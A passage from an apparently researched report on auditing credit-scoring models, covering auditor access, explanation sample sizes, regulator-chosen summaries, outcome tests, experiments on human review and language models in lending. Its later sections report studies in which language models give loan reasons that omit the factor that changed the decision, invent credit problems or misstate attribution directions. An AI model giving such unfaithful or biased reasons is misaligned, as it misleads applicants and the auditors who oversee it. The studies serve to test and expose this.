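*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which lets the auditor submit inputs and see the outputs. If a scorecard has 30 characteristics with five bins each, an auditor who sees scores can work out how it scores every applicant from 121 test applications, one as a baseline and one for each of the other four bins of every characteristic. If any pair of characteristics can interact, as in an additive model with pairs, the total rises to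 about 7,000. Boosted trees can combine inputs in any way, so the auditor could need to test all of the roughly 10^21 possible combinations. The auditor can still look for counterexamples to a particular claim, such as that estimated risk never falls as utilization rises, though failing to find one in a thousand tests would not prove the claim.

The auditor also has to confirm that the lender uses a scorecard. One way is to rebuild the scorecard from the queries and compare its scores with the lender's for random applications. If 300 in a row match, the rebuilt version is probably wrong for fewer than 1 percent of such applications.

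What an auditor can verify also depends on what the lender returns. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes between access to decisions, probabilities and log odds. If the toy lender returned only decisions, giving the refused applicant an older file would appear to have no effect, although it lowers the log odds by 0.5. Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) found that the reduction was significant on average but varied greatly between methods in the worst case. It left incorrect explanations, which would worry an auditor most, to future research. Godinot found in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that flexible models are also harder to audit reliably when a company may manipulate the audit.

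An auditor with access to the full model can read a scorecard or an additive model directly. Boosted trees have to be analyzed by computer, but the analysis can give definite answers, such as whether every tree obeys a monotone constraint.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this white-box access, and use "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code, documentation and internal tests. An auditor needs outside-the-box access to learn why a model treats a short credit history as a good sign, or why developers chose an input. Even that access doesn't settle every question. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner would struggle to show that a lender's settings were inappropriate if the model predicted well, and might lack the staff to repeat the development work.

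### How many explanations an auditor needs

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who can't choose which applications to test. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region of similar applicants and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. For example, an explanation might be that the model refuses anyone with utilization above 80 percent and a recent late payment.

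The local loss of an explanation is the share of applicants in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. The auditor chooses an acceptable loss γ, such as 10 percent, and tries to estimate how many explanations are worse than that:

L(γ) = share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ

To measure the loss, the auditor has to see other applicants in the same region. Let λ be the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region. A sample of n applicants will contain about nλ from that region. If λ is 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs a sample of about 25,000 applicants to see 25 from that region.

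Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that an auditor can succeed with a sample whose size, ignoring logarithms, grows as

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the allowed relative error in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the allowed error in the estimated share of bad explanations. They also proved that no auditing method can avoid the growth with 1/λ in general, even by combining rough estimates from many regions with only a few applicants each. For any method, they could construct a model and explanations for which a sample much smaller than this gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time.

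The number grows with the number of inputs because applicants have to be similar in more ways to belong to the same region. Suppose a region contains everyone on the same side of the median as the applicant for every input, and the inputs are unrelated:

| Inputs | Share of applicants in the region | Sample needed to see 25 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | About 26,000 |
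| 20 | 1 in 1 million | About 26 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1 billion | About 27 billion |

A lender could offer explanations that cover larger regions, but they may be less accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model's decision alternates from one sphere to the next. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear rule within a ball either gets at least a sixth of the cases in the ball wrong or covers at most 3^(1-d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, that maximum is about 1 in 20,000.

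Credit data may be easier to audit than these examples suggest. Inputs are often correlated, which puts more applicants in the same region, and a rule that mentions only two or three inputs can cover many people. The theorems also don't apply to Shapley values, which have no region or local rule. An auditor who can submit invented applications could test one explanation with 25 realistic variations instead of waiting for similar applicants. This is a strong practical argument for giving auditors query access.

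An explanation can pass this test and still be useless. For example, the rule "the model refuses people exactly like you" has a local loss of zero if its region contains only the applicant. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly notes that a perfectly faithful explanation may give no information beyond the prediction.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with query access should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, since a lender has no reason to choose explanations that reveal it. It goes too far for refusal notices, because the law requires them to give accurate reasons and someone has to check those reasons.

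### Simple models or targeted explanations

A regulator could also design its own explanation. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compared this with restricting lenders to simple models. Their theory makes four main assumptions:

- The lender wants the most accurate predictions, as measured by squared error.
- The regulator wants something different, such as a smaller gap between groups.
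- The regulator can't take in the whole model. It sees only a summary, which comes from fitting a linear formula in a few inputs to the model's predictions.
- The regulator knows how the inputs and repayment are related in the population.

One policy restricts the lender to a linear formula in a few inputs, and the regulator effectively sets its coefficients. The other allows any model, provided the coefficients in a summary of that model match the regulator's targets, so the lender chooses everything the summary leaves out.

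Let f be the lender's ideal model and g the regulator's. When the two disagree about the predictions themselves, the regulator should allow complex models if

min E[(f - g - a)²] < min E[(g - b)²]

Here a is any linear formula in the inputs used for the summary, b is any linear formula in the inputs allowed in a simple model, and E is the average over applicants. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple formula can't express.

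Suppose the regulator wants the toy lender to add 1.0 for a late payment instead of 1.2, and agrees with the rest of the formula. The disagreement is 0.2L, so a summary based on late payments captures all of it and the left side is zero. A simple model based only on late payments would ignore utilization and file age, so the regulator does better by allowing the full formula and controlling how it treats late payments. A simple model becomes more attractive if the two sides disagree about many interactions that a short summary would miss.

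The regulator should therefore choose a summary that uses the inputs that best predict where it disagrees with the lender, even if another summary describes the model better overall. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between groups, those are the inputs that best predict group membership.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 518 variables to predict repayment over two years, and held back a fifth of the files for testing. The simple models were linear regressions on five variables. The simulated lender approved anyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repayment. The approval gap is the difference between non-minority and minority applicants, with minority status inferred from names and addresses:

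| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted summary, the complex model was more accurate than either simple model and had almost no approval gap. In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. Blattner and colleagues modeled the recession by assuming that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times and that none of them would default in good times. The complex model with a targeted summary had an error of 0.156 in bad times and 0.125 in good times, compared with 0.175 and 0.133 for the regulator's preferred simple model.

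The results are weaker evidence against readable models than they may seem. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of only 0.0959, so most of the simple models' disadvantage came from using five variables rather than from being linear. Blattner and colleagues report similar results with ten and twenty variables, but they didn't test an additive model or a full scorecard.

The approach avoids much of the conflict of interest because the regulator chooses the summary and can compute it from the model's scores for a sample of applicants. However, the theory assumes that the lender's only goal is accuracy. A lender with another goal could pursue it in the part of the model the summary leaves out.

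### Auditing outcomes instead

An auditor can also back-test a model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, without relying on explanations. If a lender makes 1,000 loans with a predicted default risk of 5 percent, it should see about 50 defaults. Chance alone would rarely take the number below 36 or above 64, so 80 defaults would suggest a problem. The test works equally well for scorecards and boosted trees, and the lender can't improve the result by choosing a different explanation.

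A lender's bad outcomes might be due to a recession rather than its model. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) warn in *Regulating Algorithms* that judging lenders only by outcomes can punish them for bad luck. Blattner and colleagues add that evidence about outcomes arrives late and that the threat of punishment could make lenders too cautious.

The Federal Reserve's suggestions for validation include comparing a model with a simpler one, which can help to distinguish between the two explanations. If a scorecard also predicted 50 defaults for the same loans, the economy is a likely cause. If it predicted 75, the complex model probably missed something that the scorecard captured.

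According to Gillis and colleagues, a regulator can test a lender's model on past or invented applications after the lender has trained it but before the lender starts using it. Such testing is rarely possible with a loan officer's judgment. But the regulator may need the training data and enough expertise to evaluate a complex model.

Error rates by group can reveal problems that overall accuracy hides. Among applicants who would have repaid, for example, a lender might refuse 10 percent in one group and 20 percent in another. To calculate these rates, an auditor would need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, but the lender has no repayment record for them. Some may have borrowed elsewhere, but their repayment may not represent that of applicants who found no lender. Data on group membership may also be missing. Alcarva inferred it from surnames and location, but cautions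 that this method makes errors and can introduce bias.

Outcome tests are useful even for a model that anyone can read. Alcarva's logistic regression left out sensitive attributes, yet the disadvantaged group's approval rate was only about two-thirds of everyone else's. No one could have calculated that ratio from the coefficients without knowing how the inputs were distributed in each group.

Good outcomes don't show that a lender's reasons are accurate. Two lenders could make identical decisions while only one sends reasons that match its model. Back-testing would also have missed the asthma problem in the pneumonia model. Averages can hide differences in how lenders treat people. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* points out that two lenders can report the same disparate-impact ratio even if one of them relies on the opaque part of its model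 much more often for protected groups.

### Why an attribution cannot settle whether a model discriminates

Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a recent late payment and uses no other input. Two groups, A and B, are the same size, and 10 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have a recent late payment. The lender therefore approves 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B.

When a model adds 1.2 to the log odds for a late payment and never uses group membership, the attribution to membership depends on how the explanation method fills in missing inputs. Membership gets zero if the method draws them independently of the known inputs. If it draws them conditional on the known inputs, membership gets 0.06 for each member of group B. Late payments contribute an average of 0.24 across all applicants and 0.36 within group B, so learning only that someone belongs to group B adds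 0.12. Learning this adds nothing once the payment record is known, and the method averages the two values to get 0.06.

Both numbers are correct, but an auditor can't determine from them whether the lender discriminates. They don't show whether late payments predict default equally well in both groups, whether another model could be as accurate with a smaller gap, or what the developers intended. The attribution would be 0.06 whether the developers chose late payments because they predict default or because they are more common in group B. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes a similar criticism of SHAP, which can divide attribution between race and a correlated input such as zip code in a way that misleads people about the source of discrimination.

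Averaging attributions over all applicants can hide a problem in one part of the market. Babaei and colleagues studied models that predict mortgage rejections from US data (*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, 2026). Race appeared to have little influence in the full sample but a lot among applications for large loans. An earlier study had found a random forest fairer than logistic regression, but Babaei and colleagues found both unfair for large loans.

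*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) proposes attributing the gap between groups, instead of the score, to the model's inputs. The attributions must add up to the measured gap, so reassigning credit among inputs cannot hide it. In the example, late payments would account for the whole 20-point difference in approval rates. After measuring the gap, the auditor can use the attributions to see which input to investigate, but still has to decide whether the lender can justify the gap.

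### Reproducing a past decision

An auditor investigating an old refusal has to reproduce the decision as well as the score. Suppose the toy lender refused someone with a late payment and a young file, whose score was -1.3, when the cutoff was -1.5. If the lender has since loosened the cutoff to -1.2, it would approve the same application today. The lender therefore needs a record of the old cutoff, inputs and model version, any fixed rules and the order in which it applied them, and any override by a loan officer.

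An auditor who sees the model's inputs but not the data behind them may miss an error in how the lender calculated them. For example, if the lender stored "utilization: high" but not the balance and credit limit, the auditor could reproduce the score without noticing that the lender had calculated utilization incorrectly. The auditor can check the calculation if the lender keeps the original credit report and the code that turned it into inputs. To reproduce the model itself, the auditor would also need the training data as they were when the model was trained, the training code and settings, and the random seed.

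A successful rerun shows that the stored files produce the stored result, but not that the lender used those files when it made the decision. The lender could make later changes detectable by giving an auditor a digital fingerprint of each model before using it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, and altered files produce a different code. The auditor can also compare the stored reasons with the letters applicants have kept, which the lender can't edit.

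The Federal Reserve's guidance covers documentation and inventories of models but doesn't mention records of individual decisions. A bank that buys its model would need the vendor to keep each version available for as long as an applicant or examiner might question decisions made with it.

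## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Explanations often make people feel that they understand a model, but several experiments on lending have found that they improve people's decisions little or not at all, and some have found that they make decisions worse. Researchers therefore try to separately measure people's understanding (for example, whether they can predict the model's output), their trust (whether they follow the model or feel confident about it) and the accuracy of their decisions.

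### Consumers checking a refusal

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues ran an experiment with 8,860 adults for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025). They asked participants to imagine that five invented credit applications were their own. For each one, participants saw the applicant's profile, an algorithm's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

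The algorithm was a decision tree that predicted missed payments. It correctly approved one applicant, correctly refused another and wrongly refused the other three. The first of these three refusals relied on a debt-collection account that didn't appear in the applicant's profile. The second relied entirely on debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. The third ignored several relevant inputs, including an income of £280,000.

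Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation:

- Data: all the inputs available to the algorithm, their sources and the averages for past applicants.
- Features: only the inputs the algorithm considered, with their importance and the direction of their effect.
- Combination: the features explanation plus sources and averages.
- Combination with rule: the same, plus the exact thresholds the algorithm applied.

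The table gives the result for the data group and the difference from it, in percentage points, for the others:

| Share of participants who | Data | Features | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a decision correctly, all five cases | 82% | -3 | -4 | -7 |
| Caught the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught the reliance on one input | 77% | -6 | -6 | -18 |
| Caught the failure to use relevant inputs | 51% | -11 | -15 | -20 |
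| Identified the most important input | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Participants who learned more about how the algorithm worked understood it better in one respect and felt more confident, but they caught fewer errors in its reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

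Every group received an explanation, so the results only compare explanations with each other. Three of the five decisions were wrong, probably a much higher share than a real applicant would expect. Someone who challenged every refusal without reading anything would have scored 80 percent. Participants didn't do this, since more than 90 percent in every group accepted the correct refusal. But no applicant was wrongly approved, and both errors of reasoning involved people with very high incomes, so common sense was unusually helpful.

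A US refusal notice is most like the features explanation, although it doesn't have to give the direction of each effect. If the results carry over, such a notice might help applicants spot a mistake in their credit file but would be less useful for questioning the lender's model.

### Reviewing a model's recommendation

A loan officer who reviews a model's recommendation has to decide when to overrule it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) studied this kind of decision with 288 people recruited online, who each decided eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's recommendation, confidence and past accuracy. Each of the other four groups also saw a different type of explanation, based on similar cases, the contribution of each input, rules or counterfactuals.

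Explanations that show each input's contribution, such as those from SHAP and LIME, did not significantly improve participants' accuracy. The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect on their behavior, and the odds that they would agree with the AI were about 3.4 times as great when its confidence was high. Participants read that the AI was 83 percent accurate, but it was right in only 63 percent of the cases they saw, so agreeing with it was often a mistake.

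Exploratory analyses linked counterfactual explanations to more accurate decisions. The gain seems to have come mainly from cases where the AI was wrong. But participants found these explanations harder to understand than the ones based on input contributions, so a bank that chose the explanations its staff rated clearest might have rejected the most useful kind.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether letting people ask questions would improve their decisions. The 306 participants first judged each loan application alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Some could explore several kinds of explanation on a dashboard, while others got them through a chat interface. The chat interface modestly improved understanding and trust, but users of both followed the AI too often when it was wrong. Using a language model to hold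 the conversation made this worse. He et al. think the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the AI.

A numerical example shows why trust and accuracy need to be measured separately. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, and a reviewer overturns 30 percent of its mistakes and 5 percent of its correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 30 decisions and spoils 45, so the bank ends up with 885 correct decisions, 15 fewer than without review. To improve on this model, a reviewer has to overturn its mistakes at more than nine times the rate at which they overturn its correct decisions.

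If an explanation makes the reviewer trust the model more and halves both rates, the total rises to about 892, but the reviewer now catches only 15 of the model's 100 mistakes. A bank that looked only at total accuracy would conclude that the explanation had made review more effective.

Reviewers may also prefer not to see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had participants act as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Participants overrode the AI's profit-maximizing recommendations more often when an explanation showed that the AI counted being female or non-White against a borrower. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial or left out demographics. A bank that pays its officers by loan performance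 could therefore give them a reason to ignore accurate explanations.

### Reading a model to find its mistakes

Model builders can use explanations to improve the model. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, tried this on short-term loans in the UK. They started with a fast and frugal tree, a short list of questions, each of which can end the decision. In their example, the tree refuses anyone who has been in their job for five years or less, then anyone who has ever defaulted, and approves everyone else.

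The procedure then has three steps:

1. Train a group of neural networks on the inputs that the tree selected.
2. Plot how each input, and each pair of inputs, affects the networks' predictions.
3. Have a person use the plots to reorder the questions or add branches, with at most one extra branch per question.

To compare trees, Gadzinski and Castello use a weighted accuracy:

w × sensitivity + (1 - w) × specificity

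Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the tree classifies correctly, specificity is the share of negatives it classifies correctly, and w is the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. If 5 percent of borrowers default, a rule that approves everyone is 95 percent accurate, but its weighted accuracy is only 0.5 when w is 0.5.

The revised trees predicted significantly better than the original and remained readable. This supports using a complex model to find patterns that a simple one can use. But the study was a modeling exercise with no experiment on readers, so it doesn't show whether other model builders would choose good branches from the same plots.

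*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on how explanations affect their readers. In total, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All four versions made identical predictions for typical apartments, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

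In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model's coefficients were best at predicting its output. They were also a quarter of a point more confident in it, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. But they didn't follow it any more closely, even though participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, including at predicting the model's output.

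The researchers then tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone who could see the coefficients could work out why. In the first two experiments, however, those participants corrected the price less than people who saw only a black box:

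| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

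The third experiment also measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move toward the model after seeing its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate - first estimate| / |model's prediction - first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one.

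Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd layout because the coefficients overloaded them with information. The last two experiments fit this account and suggest two simple remedies: asking reviewers to form their own view first, and flagging unusual cases. For example, a lender could warn a loan officer when an applicant's combination of income, debt and credit history is rare in the training data.

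Later work has not shown that transparency reliably improves accuracy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) had people predict bike demand with a transparent or a black-box model and found no significant difference in their average error (p = 0.09). The task was different, so the study does not directly replicate the apartment experiments. In credit, the result closest to that of the apartment experiments is Belton and colleagues' finding that seeing the exact rule made people less likely to challenge it.

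The apartment experiments are weaker evidence about bank validators, because the participants were members of the public judging one apartment at a time. A validator looks for faults in the whole model and has much longer to do it. The researchers, who were looking for a weakness in the model, found one by reading it. They saw its large coefficient for bathrooms and used that to design the overpriced apartment. The asthma curve similarly revealed a weakness to doctors. None of these experiments asked bank validators to find a planted error.

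### Whether trained staff do better

Most of the participants in these experiments were not bank staff. Those in Cau and Spano's study rated their familiarity with loan applications at 1.8 out of 5 on average, and earned £2.70 plus 12 pence for each correct decision. A loan officer knows more about credit, may face consequences for a bad loan and sees the same system every day. Expertise could make explanations more useful. Cau and Spano cite an earlier study on predicting reoffending, in which explanations showing how much each input contributed to the prediction worked better when people had some knowledge of the subject.

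The largest test with professionals is less encouraging. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2023), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a loan or a job. About two-thirds had help from an AI that graded each applicant and used plus and minus signs to show how each characteristic contributed to the grade. The loan decisions were based on a game in which other volunteers had decided how much borrowed money to return, and participants' pay depended on the results.

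Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they chose the applicant it recommended only about 55 percent of the time, even when the recommendation was clear, and earned no more than colleagues who had no AI. These professionals trusted the AI too little, unlike the online volunteers in the loan experiments, who had trusted it too much. Professional experience may therefore change the kind of mistake people make without removing it, although the tasks also differed. Every professional who got the AI's advice also got its explanation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of explanations.

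Evidence from real lending suggests that loan officers can add profit when they review an AI's recommendations. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company whose loan officers make the final decision on small business loans after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when decisions drew on soft information, such as impressions that are hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. This fits the general case for human review, since an officer who only rereads the model's inputs has little to add. The study doesn't show that explaining the model helped the officers.

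How a bank instructs its staff may matter too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. He et al. cite similar results outside lending, where making people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), a public register of economics experiments, planned to measure how personalized interventions affect the accuracy of 200 loan underwriters, officers and others.

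### Human review as a safeguard

European rules rely partly on human review to protect applicants from unfair automated decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues tested this protection by giving some professionals an AI that used gender and nationality and others a "fair" AI that ignored both. The first group was told that relying on its AI could lead to discrimination, and the grades showed how much gender and nationality counted. That group still followed its AI as readily as the other group followed the fair one.

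Without AI, participants favored women and German applicants. The discriminatory AI, which favored men and Germans, shifted their choices against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but participants still favored Germans because they continued to act on their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

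These results appear to conflict with Chan's, in which explanations that revealed discrimination led to more overrides. The experiments differed in their payments, their applicants and how they presented the discrimination. People in Chan's experiment also avoided such explanations when they had money at stake, so neither result suggests that a bank can rely on its reviewers to notice and correct a biased model.

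Some financial officials have similar doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a person in each decision. FCA and Bank of England staff wrote in 2019 that managers accountable for a model must ensure it has appropriate testing and controls, and those duties don't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem in one application among thousands.

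People can still help at some points in the process. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, front-desk staff at banks help applicants avoid input errors and pass some cases to risk analysts. Participants in Belton and colleagues' experiment caught wrong data more often than any other type of error. Applicants and front-desk staff can compare a record with the facts, but they cannot easily tell whether a model gives too much weight to one input.

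A bank can record every override and its outcome to measure whether its reviewers improve decisions. Suppose officers approve 1,000 applicants whom the model would have refused, with an average predicted default risk of 20 percent. If about 200 default, the officers have shown no ability to pick out the safer applicants, but if only 120 default, the officers probably know something that the model's predictions leave out. The bank can't run the same check on applicants whom the model would have approved and the officers refused, because it never lent to them.

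## Language models and transaction-history models in lending

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A lender could use one to decide on applications, or only to put another model's attributions into words. Some lenders train similar networks on their customers' transactions, which improves accuracy but replaces named inputs with learned numbers. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so it covers neither use of a language model.

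### When the language model decides

A scorecard's reasons come from the same points that determine its decision, whereas a language model generates both its decision and its reasons by predicting what text should come next. It has learned what people usually write about loans, so it can produce a plausible reason for either approval or denial, but nothing ensures that this reason matches the factors that determined the decision.

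Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, changed one detail in loan applications and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited it. On 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion. Where the decision changed, only 12.4 percent of the responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the written reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as decisive in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A refusal letter based on the ratio would have looked reasonable but would have omitted the detail that changed the decision.

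Asking the model how it uses each input may not help either. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small open models whether each numeric input had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with SHAP values. The answers matched the SHAP values for 25 to 57 percent of inputs on average, depending on the model and the wording of the question, while guessing would match 33 percent. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the answers reflected the inputs' names, since words like "cash" and "profit" sound favorable. Larger models might do better, but a lender would still have to check their answers, and the SHAP calculation for the loan data took about 440 runs of the language model per applicant.

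### Refusal reasons that change with the neighborhood

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an applicant's neighborhood affects the stated reasons as well as the decision. The researchers took 8,373 home-purchase applications that US lenders had refused in 2023, all from neighborhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They made a second version of each, set in a mostly White neighborhood of the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They changed only the neighborhood's relative income and the minority share of its population, keeping the applicant's income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio the same.

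Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters approved or denied each version. For denials, they chose from nine standard reasons used in US mortgage data. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two versions separately for each of three groups in five states, which gives 15 comparisons per model:

| Model | Average gap in denial rates | Comparisons with significantly more denials | With more reasons per denial | With more use of "other" |
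|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 | 12 | 11 |

All counts are for differences that went against the minority neighborhoods. The last two columns include only applications that the model denied in both versions.

Mistral-7B listed "other" as a reason in 51.3 percent of denials when applications came from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, compared with 7.7 percent when the same applications came from White neighborhoods. An audit of approval rates alone would have found little wrong with the model. But "other" gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute, and Regulation B requires specific reasons.

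Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. The prompt, the text given to the model, contained no credit information, yet Llama-Open-Finance-8B often listed credit history as a reason. It did so in 52.6 percent of denials for Black neighborhoods in Georgia, compared with 45.9 percent for the White-neighborhood versions. The gap suggests that the neighborhood influenced the choice of reason. It is also a serious problem that the model so often invented credit problems for applicants in White neighborhoods.

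The models' reasons also differed from the lenders'. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of reasons that a model and a lender shared by the number of distinct reasons across the two lists. If the lender's only reason was debt, and the model's were debt, collateral and credit history, the overlap would be one-third. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

Instructing the models to be fair did not reliably help. Telling them to ignore the neighborhood reduced Llama-3.1-8B's gap in denial rates from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly increased Qwen2.5-7B's. Telling them to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised the number of comparisons with significantly more use of "other" from 20 to 35 out of 60.

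These effects may differ in size at a real lender. The applications lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood, and a careful lender would not give a model the neighborhood's minority share. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that most of the models were not trained on, and did not test the larger commercial models that a lender would be more likely to use. A lender can still run the same paired test on its own system and compare the reasons as well as the approvals.

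### When the language model only writes the explanation

If a conventional model makes the decision, the lender has an attribution to check the language model's text against. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often such texts are right. They trained random forests on four datasets, including the German credit data, without using protected characteristics such as sex. For 100 people with an adverse decision in each dataset, they gave five language models the person's details and the three largest SHAP values, and asked for a short explanation. The results for the German credit data were:

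| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Across the four datasets, 86 percent of the errors in direction cited something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. In the German data, for example, having a "critical" credit history lowers the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly, presumably because it sounds wrong. Such errors mislead applicants and hide odd behavior from anyone reviewing the model. A similar error could have hidden the asthma problem from doctors by describing asthma as a danger.

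The errors affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini tended to list the checking account first regardless of its SHAP value, but the checking account was less often the main factor for women. The text therefore gave the correct main factor in 65 percent of cases for women and 90 percent for men.

Other differences arose from showing the language model a protected characteristic. When explaining law school rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer, typically that race and gender had played no role, for 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white ones. The explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with a disclaimer mentioned fewer of the applicant's other details. Withholding the protected characteristics removed most of these differences but not the factual errors. Even then, only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups.

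A lender can check each letter before sending it:

1. Extract every factor the letter mentions, with its value, direction and rank.
2. Compare these with the applicant's record and the stored attribution.
3. Check that every principal reason appears.
4. Replace any letter that fails with approved standard wording, or send it to a member of staff.

Suppose the toy lender's attribution is 1.6 for the late payment, 1.3 for utilization and 0.5 for the short credit history. A letter that lists utilization first gets the rank wrong, and one that describes the short credit history as a strength gets the direction wrong. A letter that mentions only the late payment contains no false statement, so the lender needs the third step to catch the omission.

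Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model for the first step, and 94 of the 100 extractions they checked by hand were fully correct. At that rate, the checker would misread something in about 6,000 of 100,000 letters. Fixed phrases chosen by a program avoid this problem, so a language model is easier to justify for answering an applicant's follow-up questions than for writing the notice. No check of the text can detect an error in the attribution itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) similarly concludes that language models should write from auditable rankings and not replace the attribution method.

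### Leaving the score to a conventional model

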